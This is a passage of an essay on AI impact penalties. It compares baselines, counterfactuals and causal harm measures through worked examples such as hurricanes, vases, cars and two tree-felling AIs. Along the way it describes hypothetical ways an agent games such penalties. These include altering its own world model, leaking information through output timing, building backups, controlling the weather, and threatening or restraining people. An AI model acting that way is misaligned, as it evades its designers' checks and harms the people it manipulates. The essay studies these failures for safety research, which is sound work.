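where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything the agent considers possible. Suppose a hurricane hits a certain coast one year in ten, and any action at all reshuffles next year's weather. The probability that the coast is hit in one case and spared in the other is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so every ordinary action has an actual penalty of 0.18. Its foreseeable penalty is 0, because the probability of a hurricane is 0.1 either way. An AI that deliberately causes a hurricane gets 0.9 on both. The foreseeable penalty therefore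 leaves ordinary actions free and still counts the deliberate hurricane in full.

The result depends on how little the agent knows. As a crude model, suppose that a hundred small disturbances determine whether the hurricane comes, and that it comes if an odd number of them occur. If the agent gives each disturbance an independent chance of 10%, adding one more of its own changes the probability of a hurricane by about two in ten billion. If it is nearly certain that each won't occur, giving it a chance of only 0.1%, the change is 0.82. Lindner and colleagues conclude that agents with better predictions will have a stronger incentive to do nothing. They advise against limiting an agent's ability to predict, because it needs this ability to avoid doing harm.

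The foreseeable penalty can also discourage an agent from finding things out. If an action is as likely to cause a hurricane as to prevent one, its foreseeable penalty is zero until the agent learns which it will do. Naiff and Goel point out the more direct danger that an agent could alter its own model of the world so that it believes its impact is low.

Philosophers have independent reasons to ignore some unforeseeable effects. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, discusses Hilary Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which changes which children they conceive, and so affects the whole future. Greaves thinks we can ignore such effects if we have no more reason to expect them from one choice than from the other. Friederich adds Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. A cause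 is sensitive if slightly different circumstances would have stopped it from producing the effect. A light switch turns on a lamp in almost any circumstances, but helping the old lady leads to the birth of a particular child only because countless other details were just right. Those details were as crucial as the help, so it is arbitrary to call the help "the" cause.

The apricots are a sensitive cause in this sense, which supports Armstrong and Levinstein's judgement about the election. But the penalty can't depend on sensitivity alone. If the AI knew that apricots would get Alice elected and served them for that reason, most of us would want the penalty to count her election.

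Arbital objects that a penalty on foreseeable effects might permit an AI to release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Whether the penalty would permit this depends on which facts the designers include in it. Suppose a poison will kill ten random people in a city of a million. Each resident's chance of dying rises by only 0.00001, so a penalty on the largest change for any one person is negligible, while a penalty on the expected number of deaths counts all ten.

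Including totals doesn't stop offsetting, though. In the country of ten million, cancer gives each person on average a 0.25% chance of dying this year. Suppose the AI cures cancer and then kills 25,000 people, choosing them at random in proportion to their former risk of dying of cancer. Everyone's chance of dying and the expected total are then the same as before. Unless the designers also compare causes of death, the foreseeable penalty on deaths is zero. Ignoring unpredictable effects solves the problem of chaos here but makes the killings harder to detect.

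### Controlling the weather

Yudkowsky also expects an AI to respond to chaos by trying to remove it. Arbital describes three AIs under the heading of stasis incentives. The first edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. The second spreads across galaxies to keep everything there on its expected course. The third paints cars pink with tiny machines that also quietly set up a weather-control system. The system prevents the AI's later tasks from disturbing the weather, though it does not undo the disturbance the AI has already caused.

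Suppose the AI expects a hundred further tasks, each of which would otherwise incur a penalty of 1 for disturbing the weather. If setting up weather control incurs a single penalty of 20, the AI reduces its total penalty by 80. Armstrong's robot similarly accepted one penalty for blocking its own movements to avoid several later ones. The agents in *SafeLife 1.0* that destroyed newly generated patterns were also removing change they had not caused, though on a much smaller scale and under a penalty that compared the world with its starting state.

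This objection is strongest against penalties on actual differences. Under a penalty on foreseeable differences, an AI that can't predict how its actions affect the weather isn't penalised for disturbing it, so it has no penalty to avoid by controlling it. Controlling the weather could also add to the penalty. Without the AI, the air pressure in Dhaka next year could take a wide range of values, but a control system might narrow that range. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the probabilities of these values with and without the AI, so it should count the change as a large impact. The defence is weaker if the AI can predict the weather well, because it is then penalised for disturbing the weather and knows the course it would have to restore.

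Some effects are easy to foresee but still distort the penalty. Naiff and Goel discuss Armstrong's orbit imbalance problem, in which an AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly to one side. The AI can estimate how this will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human is a trivial impact compared with displacing all that mass. If the measure multiplies mass by distance, shifting the Earth by a hundredth of a millimetre counts as much as moving all of humanity about 150,000 kilometres.

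A coarser description of the world would not help, because planets are large enough to remain in it. The designers have to decide that people matter more than orbits. Arbital's reason for pursuing low impact was the hope that it would be simpler than a full account of what people value. The orbit problem suggests that designers need at least part of that account.

### Abilities, single steps and permitted effects

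Ability-based measures avoid some of these problems. Waving an arm may change next year's weather, but neither that nor a slight change in the Earth's orbit prevents the agent from moving boxes or carrying vases. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments offer some evidence for this. Agents with an attainable utility penalty coped with randomly appearing cells, but agents penalised for every changed cell did not.

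The advantage of relative reachability depends on describing the world coarsely. Suppose a state records the position of every air molecule. After any action, the agent could reach almost none of the exact states it could have reached by doing nothing, so relative reachability would give every action nearly the same score.

Ability-based measures also omit harms that leave the agent's own abilities intact. A hurricane that destroys a city might not prevent a powerful AI from doing anything it could do before. Naiff and Goel argue more generally that a powerful enough agent can take high-impact actions without losing its ability to achieve its goals, because it has so many actions to choose from.

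The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo earlier actions, but it does not solve the problem of chaos. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment, an action and the no-op lead to fundamentally different states even if the comparison starts only one step back.

Its protection against offsetting also seems to have a gap, because an agent can choose an action that contains its own cancellation. Lewis mentions a similar possibility in the Nixon case, where Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, disconnects the button before Nixon presses it. In the vase example, suppose the robot can put the vase on the floor or on a second belt, from which it will fall at step 5. Either choice earns the 50. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken at step 3. Suppose the penalty compares inaction rollouts up to step 20 and adds 1 for each step at which the vase differs.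 The penalty is then 18 for the floor and 2 for the second belt, so the robot chooses the second belt. If only losses count, the penalty is zero for both choices, and the robot has no incentive to prefer the second belt.

Designers could instead exempt a task's intended effects, but Arbital objects that this allows too much. If an AI has to paint cars pink, its designers want people to notice the colour, but exempting all the paint's effects would also exempt those of paint made of self-replicating machines. Comparing the result with the task's typical outcome doesn't seem right either. When an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, we want it to prevent any release of radioactivity, not to match the typical amount.

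Armstrong and Levinstein have a more careful version of the exemption. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and if its owners' fortune has grown tenfold after a year, they will announce that the advice was good. The penalty compares only worlds where they make this announcement. It therefore measures how much the world where the AI made them rich differs from one where the AI stayed off and random advice happened to make them rich. The AI is penalized for any further differences, but not for making them rich.

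The same idea would seem to help with cancer. If the comparison is with worlds where someone else found the cure, fewer people die in those worlds too, so the AI gains nothing by restoring the old death rate. A cure that replicated and consumed the biosphere would still incur a large penalty. But Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, so that the comparison worlds are not too unusual. A random choice among a thousand stocks has a one in a thousand chance of picking the best one, whereas a random message is extremely unlikely to contain a cure for cancer. The designers would also need to know what the world would be like if someone else had found the cure. To answer this ordinary counterfactual question, they would have to select the right worlds before they could score the AI's impact.

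### The dilemma and its scope

Designers face a dilemma if their penalty adds up the actual differences between the agent's outcome and an inaction baseline. If an approximate match between the two reduces the penalty, the agent can gain by cancelling its effects, including those the task was meant to produce. If only a perfect match reduces it, every act performed at a given time gets the same penalty, so the penalty can't guide the agent's choice among them.

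Most real measures would lie between these extremes. Coarser ones make cancellation easier, while finer ones let chaotic differences make up more of the score. There may be a workable middle range in a closed warehouse, where the weather hardly matters and designers can list most of what they care about. It is much less clear that one exists for an AI acting in the wider world.

Other penalties face only part of the dilemma:

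| Penalty | Can the agent gain by cancelling its effects? | Does chaos make acts score alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual differences in facts, inaction baseline | yes, if the facts are coarse | yes, if the facts are fine-grained |
| Actual differences in facts, stepwise baseline | only within a single action, if gains count | yes, if the facts are fine-grained |
| Foreseeable differences in facts, inaction baseline | yes, if the facts are coarse | only where the agent can predict chaotic effects |
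| Changes in ability, inaction baseline | yes, with most measures | only if states are fine-grained |
| Changes in ability, stepwise baseline | only within a single action, if gains count | only if states are fine-grained |

The dilemma does not apply to lists of permitted changes, because they give the agent no distance to reduce. Arbital also suggests using an impact measure to sort a plan's effects by size, so that human operators can review the largest ones. If the agent's reward did not depend on that measure, the agent would have no reason to offset its effects, but the operators would still need a measure that chaotic effects do not swamp.

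## What does it mean for the agent to have done nothing?

"If the agent had done nothing" can come true in several ways, just as "if we were in Rome or Baghdad" can. Perhaps nobody built the agent, or its owners built it but never switched it on. They might switch it off now, halfway through its work. Or it might keep running but send a blank output or follow a default policy. These alternatives can lead to very different baselines.

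Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI's outcome with a world where it never successfully starts. Krakovna and colleagues mention this option but use the no-op instead. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two differ, because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, a robot that stands motionless in a corridor for a year takes only no-ops, but people have to walk around it. This obstruction counts as an effect if the baseline is a world without the robot, but not if the baseline is a world where the robot takes only no-ops.

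Some environments lack a no-op action, and Krakovna and colleagues note that this makes it hard to express "switched off" as a policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* avoids this problem by adding a-separate table to its model. Besides the probabilities for how the environment changes after each action, the model has a table of probabilities for how it changes if nobody deploys the agent. In the paper's Minecraft example, a person goes on building their city without the AI. The extra table makes the agent's absence well defined, but someone still has to specify the probabilities in it.

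A blank output may also cover more than one course of action. Yudkowsky raised an objection of this kind in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He argued that if impact is relative to a privileged null action, the AI will always take that action and then optimise whatever the action's definition leaves open, such as when the output is displayed. For example, if "sending nothing" means showing a blank screen at some point within the hour, an AI that can choose any of 3,600 seconds can convey nearly 12 bits of information through the delay. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and that shuffling electrons one way or another hardly changes the probability it gives to any particular claim. This answers the worry about accidental effects, but if the designers count every blank output as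 zero impact, the AI could still use the delay to send a message on purpose.

### The car on the winding road

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road to illustrate the trouble with no-ops. At any moment, a no-op would lead to a crash. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent can spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

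Suppose the penalty gives a crash a weight of 100 and spilled coffee a weight of 1, and counts only losses. The agent steers around a bend and knocks over the coffee. In the inaction rollout from its current state, the agent stops steering and the car crashes at the next bend. In the rollout from the baseline state, the car crashes at the first bend. Both rollouts end with a wrecked car and spilled coffee, so the penalty is 0, apart from a slight difference in timing. If the default were to follow the road, the coffee would stay in its cup in the baseline and the penalty would be 1.

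Steering can incur a penalty if gains count as well as losses and the agent compares only the next state. Steering keeps the car on the road instead of in a ditch, which is a change of 100 from the baseline, whereas letting go of the wheel changes nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* warns in a footnote that the agent may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

Starting the comparison earlier helps only if the car was safe at that point. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

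| What "did nothing" means | What happens to the car | Does spilling coffee add to the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| No-op now | crashes | no |
| No-ops since taking over from a driver at speed | crashes | no |
| No-ops since the car was parked | stays parked | yes |
| Nobody installed the agent | a person drives it | yes, unless that person would have spilled it |
| Default policy of following the road | stays on the road | yes |

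The parked car is not a good baseline either, because the whole journey then counts as deviation.

### Three ways of supposing that the agent is off

Even if "did nothing" means that the agent is off, the baseline depends on how we suppose that it is off. We can condition on its being off, as if we had just learned it. We can intervene to turn it off, leaving the causes of its state as they were. Or we can backtrack to whatever would have led to its being off.

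Here is a made-up example. A kitchen robot runs every day unless there is a power cut or its owner is away. On average, there is a power cut on one day in 100 and the owner is away on three, and the two never coincide. A power cut spoils 12 frozen meals, and when the owner is away, 2 fresh meals go off. Let $C$ be 1 if there is a power cut and $A$ be 1 if the owner is away, with both 0 otherwise. Let $D$ be the number of meals that the robot spoils when it runs. Whether the robot runs ($R$) and how many meals spoil in total ($M$) are then

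$$R := 1 - C - A, \qquad M := 12C + 2A + R \times D$$

Today the power is on and the owner is at home, so the robot is running.

If we condition on the robot being off, the reason is a power cut with probability 1/4 and the owner being away with probability 3/4, so the expected number of spoiled meals is (12 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 4.5. If we intervene, we replace the equation for $R$ with $R := 0$. The power stays on and the owner stays at home, so no meals spoil. If we backtrack, we keep the equations and change an outside factor. Suppose the owner nearly went away this morning, while the power supply was never close to failing. Then the smallest change that turns the robot off is for the owner to leave, and 2 meals spoil.

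Here the penalty is the difference in expected spoiled meals. The table compares a careful robot, which spoils no meals, with a careless one, which spoils 5.

| How we suppose the robot is off | Spoiled meals in baseline | Penalty for careful robot | Penalty for careless robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervening | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Backtracking | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the intervention gives the careful robot no penalty. Under conditioning, the careless robot does better than the careful one, because the baseline includes damage from power cuts that switching off the robot would not have caused. Under backtracking, a robot can avoid any penalty by spoiling exactly 2 meals. Backtracking would also give a baseline of 4.5 if we ignored today's facts and considered only how common each cause is.

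Conditioning on more facts doesn't fix the problem in this model. If the robot conditions on the power being on and the owner being at home, the equations imply that the robot is not off. The probability that it is off is then zero, so ordinary probabilities conditional on its being off are undefined.

### The noisy wire

In Armstrong and Levinstein's setup, the wire that carries the start signal has a tiny chance of failing, so there is another way for the AI to be off. Suppose the kitchen robot has such a wire, and it blocks one signal in a million. If the power is on, the owner is at home and the wire blocks the signal, no meals spoil, so conditioning on these three facts gives the same baseline as intervening.

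Designers can make the AI almost certain to start, because it doesn't matter how rarely the wire fails. The result does depend on which event the AI conditions on. If it conditions only on being off, and not on the blocked signal, then a power cut or an absent owner is about 40,000 times more likely than the wire to be the reason it is off, and the baseline stays at about 4.5.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* contains an earlier version of the idea. In it, an AI's only action is to write the source code for a second AI that will do the actual work. The code passes along a wire, and a random event occasionally erases it. The question "What if the second AI did not exist?" then becomes "What if the event had erased the code?" The first AI still has to locate this event in its model of the world, but Armstrong considers that much simpler than dealing with the difficulties of other approaches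 to counterfactuals.

Neither work mentions Lewis's miracles, but a blocked signal plays much the same role as a small miracle. History stays the same until just before the AI would have started, and then a small local event prevents it from starting. Unlike a miracle, the event breaks no law, so the AI can give it an ordinary probability and condition on it. The wire also resembles an intervention. When we intervene, we cut the link between the AI's start and its causes in a model, whereas the designers build a device in which chance occasionally cuts that link. Similarly, when a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a randomised trial, getting it is not evidence of anything else about a patient.

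Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the wire did block the signal, people would probably doubt that the chance was so small, and would likely try again. If they restarted the AI within an hour, a baseline for the following year would contain the same AI, running for all but one hour of it. An AI that would take over the world within a month would do so in the baseline too, so comparing the two worlds at the end of the year might show almost no difference.

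Intervening only on the first attempt to start the AI has the same flaw, because people can still react to the failure. To get a world without the AI, we would have to suppose that every later attempt also fails. But people would investigate a long run of one-in-a-million failures. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting other techniques to keep the AI from taking future attempts into account, but their paper doesn't give the details.

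They also propose sealing the AI in a box, so that people can't see whether it is running. If it is off, something else answers, such as a chatbot, a person or a random selection of internet messages. People then get a message either way, so a coherent one no longer shows that the AI is running. But the choice of stand-in determines the baseline. With a chatbot in the box, the penalty encourages the AI to imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more, unless the designers make an exception for useful answers.

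### Should chance events stay the same?

The baseline also depends on what we assume about chance events that the agent doesn't affect. Suppose a vase stands in a hall where visitors knock it over on 10% of days. The robot switches on a lamp, which doesn't affect the visitors. The penalty ignores the lamp and is 1 if the vase is broken in either the outcome or the baseline but not both.

With shared randomness, the same visitors have the same accidents in the outcome and the baseline, so the penalty is always 0. With independent randomness, the accidents are drawn separately for each, so the vase's condition differs with probability 0.18, by the same calculation as in the hurricane example. A penalty on foreseeable effects instead uses the difference between the probabilities of a broken vase with and without the robot's action. The table gives the expected penalty for switching on the lamp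 and for two other actions.

| What the robot does | Shared randomness | Independent randomness | Difference between probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on the lamp | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Guards the vase all day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Independent randomness adds noise to the penalty and also gives the robot a reason to interfere, since guarding the vase lowers the expected penalty from 0.18 to 0.1. If visitors broke the vase on 70% of days, the robot would do better to smash it. The expected penalty would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for leaving the vase alone, but only 0.3 for smashing it. Unless the two outcomes are equally likely, the robot lowers its expected penalty by making the more likely one certain.

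Sharing randomness means holding outside chance events fixed, as we do with the toss in Morgenbesser's coin. This removes the incentive to interfere here, but it isn't always the best choice. Suppose the robot moves the vase to another hall, where different visitors also break it on 10% of days. The vase is no more likely to break, but the expected penalty with shared randomness is 0.18, because the accidents in the two halls usually happen on different days. The difference between the two probabilities of breakage is 0.

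Using the same random seed in a simulator doesn't guarantee shared randomness either. A seed fixes a list of random numbers, but not which event uses which number. If switching on the lamp makes the simulator draw one extra number, every later event gets a different number, and the visitors' accidents may no longer match. Designers can avoid this by giving each source of chance its own list.

Most published implementations do not use shared randomness. Krakovna and colleagues, for example, tested relative reachability using approximations that assumed a deterministic environment. Their off-switch environment was not deterministic, so they reported no results for the stepwise baseline there.

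In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues wanted a shared random seed, but their general formula gives the agent and an imagined reference agent separate luck. The agent needs $N$ steps to complete a future task from its current state, the reference agent needs $N'$ steps from the baseline state, and the value of the task is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N,\,N')}\right]$$

where $N$ and $N'$ are independent. Suppose the agent has done nothing, so both start from the same state, and the task takes one or two steps with equal probability. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the value would be 0.855 if they shared their luck, but it is only 0.8325 because they don't. In the experiments, the researchers approximated the baseline by sampling from the agent's past experience of no-ops. In a random environment this would also make the baseline's luck independent of the agent's, but chance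 seems to play no part in the gridworlds they describe.

Turner and colleagues subtract expected values in their SafeLife experiments, so random variation averages out before the subtraction, as in the last column of the table. A harmless action should then incur no penalty if the neural network has learned the expected values accurately.

*SafeLife 1.0* scores side effects by comparing a run with the agent to a run without it. The two runs have independent randomness, but averaging each over 1,000 successive states removes much of the difference this causes. Two runs without any agent still differ by about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of states, so averaging over 4,000 would roughly halve it. The score is used only to test agents, so it gives them no incentive during training to make random events more predictable.

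### Choosing a better default

For tasks like driving, designers could replace the no-op with a default policy that keeps the car on the road. Lindner and colleagues say the baseline should represent a safe policy, which experts might design, but they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard this as an open problem for any task that needs continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better form of inaction, but find it hard to define such a default without referring to the task.

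Another option is to use a human's choices as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for agents that can hand any decision over to a person. Her baseline is how well we would expect things to go if the agent always did so. In the car example, this would mean comparing the agent with the person who would otherwise be driving.

One can object that each of these defaults brings in norms, which impact penalties were supposed to make largely unnecessary. To call a policy safe, designers have to decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. A default that copies normal practice also copies its standards, so if most drivers exceed the speed limit, the agent can speed without penalty. A default based on what a human would do depends on which human we pick, and a drunk driver would set a low standard. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*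 raises a related problem about definitions of reward hacking that compare an agent with a freely chosen reference policy. If the reference policy is good, an agent can do worse than it without doing any harm.

The choice of default also affects what an agent's operator pays for insurance. Suppose an insurer charges for the gap between the expected loss from the agent's action and that from a safe default. If the action has an expected loss of 100, the gap is 90 with a default that has an expected loss of 10, but only 10 with a default that has an expected loss of 90. An operator who could choose the default afterwards would pick the second. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* therefore makes the default part of the contract, so that the operator can't choose it after seeing the charge. The parties still have to agree on what counts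 as safe.

Krakovna and colleagues' work on future tasks contains a reply to this kind of worry, which is that the baseline should represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action or a good strategy. This seems right in the sushi restaurant. Whether the person eats the dish while the agent does nothing is a factual question, and designers can answer it without deciding whether the person ought to eat. Krakovna and colleagues do assume a norm, that the agent should depart from the default only to complete its task. But that norm concerns what the agent should do, so the description of the default can still be factual.

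The reply is less convincing for the car, because "what happens by default" has more than one factual answer. If the agent stops steering, the car crashes, and if nobody had installed the agent, a person would be driving. Designers can't choose between these defaults on the facts alone. The obvious reason to prefer the human driver is that the agent should be accountable for the coffee, which is a judgement about what the penalty ought to cover. Still, making that judgement is much less work than listing everything that matters. If designers choose a careful driver as the default, they don't have to mention coffee, upholstery or the passengers' phones.

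## What if the same outcome would have happened without the agent?

An agent incurs no penalty for an outcome that the default would also have produced, whichever default its designers choose. This is right in the sushi restaurant, since the person eats the dish whatever the agent does. The rule goes wrong when the outcome would have happened anyway only because a backup would have stepped in. Philosophers who define causation in terms of counterfactuals have the same problem.

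### Two rock throwers

Lewis's *Causation* defines causes in terms of dependence. An event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without that earlier event. The first event in a chain causes the last if each later event depends on the one before it, even if the last doesn't depend directly on the first.

Philosophers often test such theories on two children, Suzy and Billy, who aim rocks at a bottle. Suppose Billy drops his rock when he sees Suzy throw, and her rock breaks the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy would have, so the breaking doesn't depend on her throw. This is preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup would have produced anyway. Lewis's chain handles this version. By the time Suzy's rock is halfway there, Billy has dropped his, so the breaking depends on her rock's flight, which depends on her throw. (This relies on Lewis's rule against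 backtracking. We suppose that the rock vanished in mid-air, not that Suzy never threw it.)

Now suppose Billy throws too, and his rock flies through the place where the bottle stood a moment earlier. The breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's rock at any point in its flight, because Billy's would have hit the bottle instead. There is therefore no chain of dependence from her throw to the breaking, and the theory wrongly implies that her throw didn't break the bottle. One could reply that without her throw the bottle would have broken slightly later, which would have been a different event. But then anything that slightly alters the breaking is a cause of it, including a breeze that slows her rock. A penalty based on perfect match has a similar fault, since every act alters something.

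### Two AIs that back each other up

Arbital describes a similar problem with impact penalties that Stuart Armstrong was the first to notice. Two AIs share a task, but if one does nothing, the other does all the work.

Suppose the two AIs clear a site of 1,000 trees, and each fells 500. The penalty is 1 for every felled tree that would be standing in the baseline.

| Who does nothing in the baseline | Trees felled in the baseline | Penalty |
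|---|---|---|
| First AI | 1,000, all by the second | 0 for the first |
| Second AI | 1,000, all by the first | 0 for the second |
| Both | 0 | 1,000 for the pair |

Together the AIs felled all 1,000 trees, but each correctly calculates that it made no difference because the other would have felled them anyway. The penalties are also too small when neither AI could fell every tree alone. If each could fell only 800, each would incur a penalty of 200, and the total of 400 would still be less than half the damage.

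Designers who know about both AIs can treat them as one agent and use the joint baseline. But an AI could also build its own backup. According to Arbital, this might add nothing to its penalty in the first round, because the two AIs together take the same steps that one would have taken alone. In the next round, each has the other as a backup. Designers could penalise the first AI for the backup's effect on later rounds, but an AI that minimises its impact across rounds also has a reason to control the weather. Owners can also create the problem by restarting a failed AI within an hour, which makes the AI its own backup.

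### Holding other factors fixed

Halpern and Pearl deal with preemption by testing for dependence while holding some other factors at their actual values. Their subject is actual causation, the question of whether one particular event caused another. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, state a version for structural causal models. If X has the value $x$ and the outcome is $o$, then $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$ when:

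1. $x$ and $o$ both actually happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and set X to $x'$, the outcome is $o'$.
3. If X consists of several variables, no smaller group of them would pass the same test.

For the late version of the bottle case, let $S$ and $B$ be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, $H_S$ and $H_B$ be 1 if their rocks hit, and $K$ be 1 if the bottle breaks:

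$$H_S := S, \qquad H_B := B \times (1 - H_S), \qquad K := \max(H_S, H_B)$$

Billy's rock actually missed, so we hold $H_B$ at 0. If we then set $S$ to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because setting $B$ to 0 leaves the bottle broken whatever we hold fixed.

A penalty built on this test works well for the two AIs. If we hold the second AI's work at 500 trees and suppose that the first does nothing, 500 trees are left. Each AI incurs a penalty of 500, and the total matches the damage. An AI can also no longer avoid the penalty by building a backup. If the backup stands idle, we hold its work at zero, and the AI that fells all 1,000 trees incurs the full penalty.

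The test works less well if the AIs don't divide the work. Suppose each sends a start signal to the same felling machine, which needs only one. The machine would still start without the first signal, and there is no intermediate event to hold fixed. On this definition, neither signal alone is a cause, but the pair is, and each signal is part of a cause. If designers penalise parts of causes without a rule for dividing the blame, each AI receives the full penalty of 1,000 for the same trees.

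An agent can also incur this kind of penalty for something it didn't change. Suppose a robot's motor gives off enough heat to warm a kitchen by 2 degrees, so the thermostat turns the radiator down and the room stays at 20 degrees. If we remove the robot but keep the radiator at its lower setting, the room is at 18. So running the robot counts as a cause of the room being at 20 rather than 18, although the room would have been at 20 without the robot.

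### Answering for what other people do

The inaction baseline can penalize an agent for too much, including other people's choices. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a high shelf to a table, and the vase's owner, who can now reach it, gives it away. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would still be on the shelf, so the robot is penalized for the vase's absence and has a reason to stop the owner. Alex Turner calls an agent clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also prevents other people from causing them. Clinginess is a form of interference, except that here the agent contributed to what it tries to prevent.

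Turner first considers a simple remedy, a baseline in which the agent does nothing but people behave as if they had seen it act. Suppose the robot tidies a kitchen by moving 4 things, and its owner is so pleased that they bake a cake and dirty 6 bowls. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for all 10 changes. Under the modified baseline it is penalized for only 4, because the owner bakes the cake there too.

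We also held the other party's behaviour fixed in the example with the two AIs, though Turner doesn't make the comparison. There, it raised each AI's penalty from 0 to 500, because the other AI would have done more if the first had done nothing. In the kitchen, it lowers the penalty from 10 to 4, because the owner would have done less if the agent had done nothing.

The remedy fails when people can respond only because of what the agent did. If the vase is still on the high shelf in the baseline, the owner can't give it away, even if we suppose that they try. Turner then describes a more general method that compares the agent's plan with stopping at each step, and doesn't hold the agent responsible for what other people choose to do. But the agent can then get people to do the damage for it, by threats if necessary. Turner suspects that designers have to choose between an agent that has a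 reason to restrain people, because it is responsible for their reactions, and one that has a reason to manipulate them, because it isn't. It is hard to see how a formula without value judgements could distinguish a person forced at gunpoint to break a vase from one who chooses to break it after something the agent did.

The trade-off may be milder than this suggests. Restraining people is itself a large effect, so an agent penalized for their reactions might instead try to influence them as little as possible.

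Lewis's theory has a similar excess of causes. A murderer's birth is a cause of the murder, because the murder would not have happened without it. Lewis accepts this and says that he has no account of how we single out one cause as "the" cause. The excess is harmless in his theory because nothing happens to the murderer's parents as a result, but an agent adjusts its behavior to everything its penalty counts. The Halpern–Pearl test doesn't remove the excess, because it lets us choose to hold nothing fixed, so anything that counterfactually depends on a single action still counts as its effect. A penalty on everything the agent causes in this sense would penalize the two AIs but leave the robot clingy.

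### Harm compared with a default action

Some researchers use causal models to penalise only effects that leave someone worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it kills no one who would otherwise have lived.

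Their measure of the harm done by action $a$ is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $y$ is the actual outcome, $\bar a$ is a default action and $U$ is the person's utility. For each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have produced, we multiply its probability, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. The agent then maximises $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is its aversion to harm. This has the form of an impact penalty, but it requires the person's utility function, which general impact penalties were meant to work without.

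With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1. The second figure assumes that the 20% of patients who are allergic to treatment 2 are as likely as other patients to recover untreated, a 50% chance. A trial couldn't confirm this, since nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The recovery rates alone are compatible with any expected harm from treatment 2 between 0 and 0.2.

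Richens and colleagues applied the measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose that improved symptoms most on average was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the 19.3 mg dose, lowering the dose could reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average improvement. "Harm" here means improving less than one would have without the drug, so the figures leave out side effects. They are also model predictions, not results from patients who switched to the lower dose.

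In a made-up example, an AI assistant manages an investment with an uncertain return. If it is averse to variance, it will reduce or cancel the investment rather than make a trade that adds $10 for certain. It treats ordinary market swings as its own doing, which is close to interference. An assistant averse to harm never reduces the expected return, but if λ is below about 12, it multiplies the investment by 20, the most it can.

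Richens and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, no objective based only on actual outcomes avoids needless harm in every environment. For each such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes could lead the agent, even after retraining, to choose a more harmful action with no gain in expected utility. The theorem doesn't imply that such a change is likely.

### When something else would have done the harm

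The basic measure fails on preemption. In another of their examples, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the measure gives Alice's theft zero harm. Richens and colleagues therefore add a path-specific version, which replaces the actual action with the default along some causal routes but not others. If we leave out the route through Eve's decision, Eve still steals nothing in the alternative and Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft counts as harmful. For the two AIs, leaving out the route through the other AI's response gives 500 trees each, as the Halpern–Pearl test did.

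The equations don't determine when to leave out a route, so someone has to decide. Richens and colleagues give two cases with the same equations. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead painlessly, which stops Eve from torturing him to death. Richens and colleagues leave out the route through Eve in the first case, so the theft is harmful, and keep it in the second, so the shooting isn't. They reply that "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous between two kinds of harm. This is reasonable for someone judging a case afterwards, but an agent that calculates its own penalty needs the choice made in advance.

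Beckers and colleagues build the Halpern–Pearl test into the definition of harm. For them, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome with utility below a default $d$, rather than some better outcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper they later expanded, measure the amount as

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

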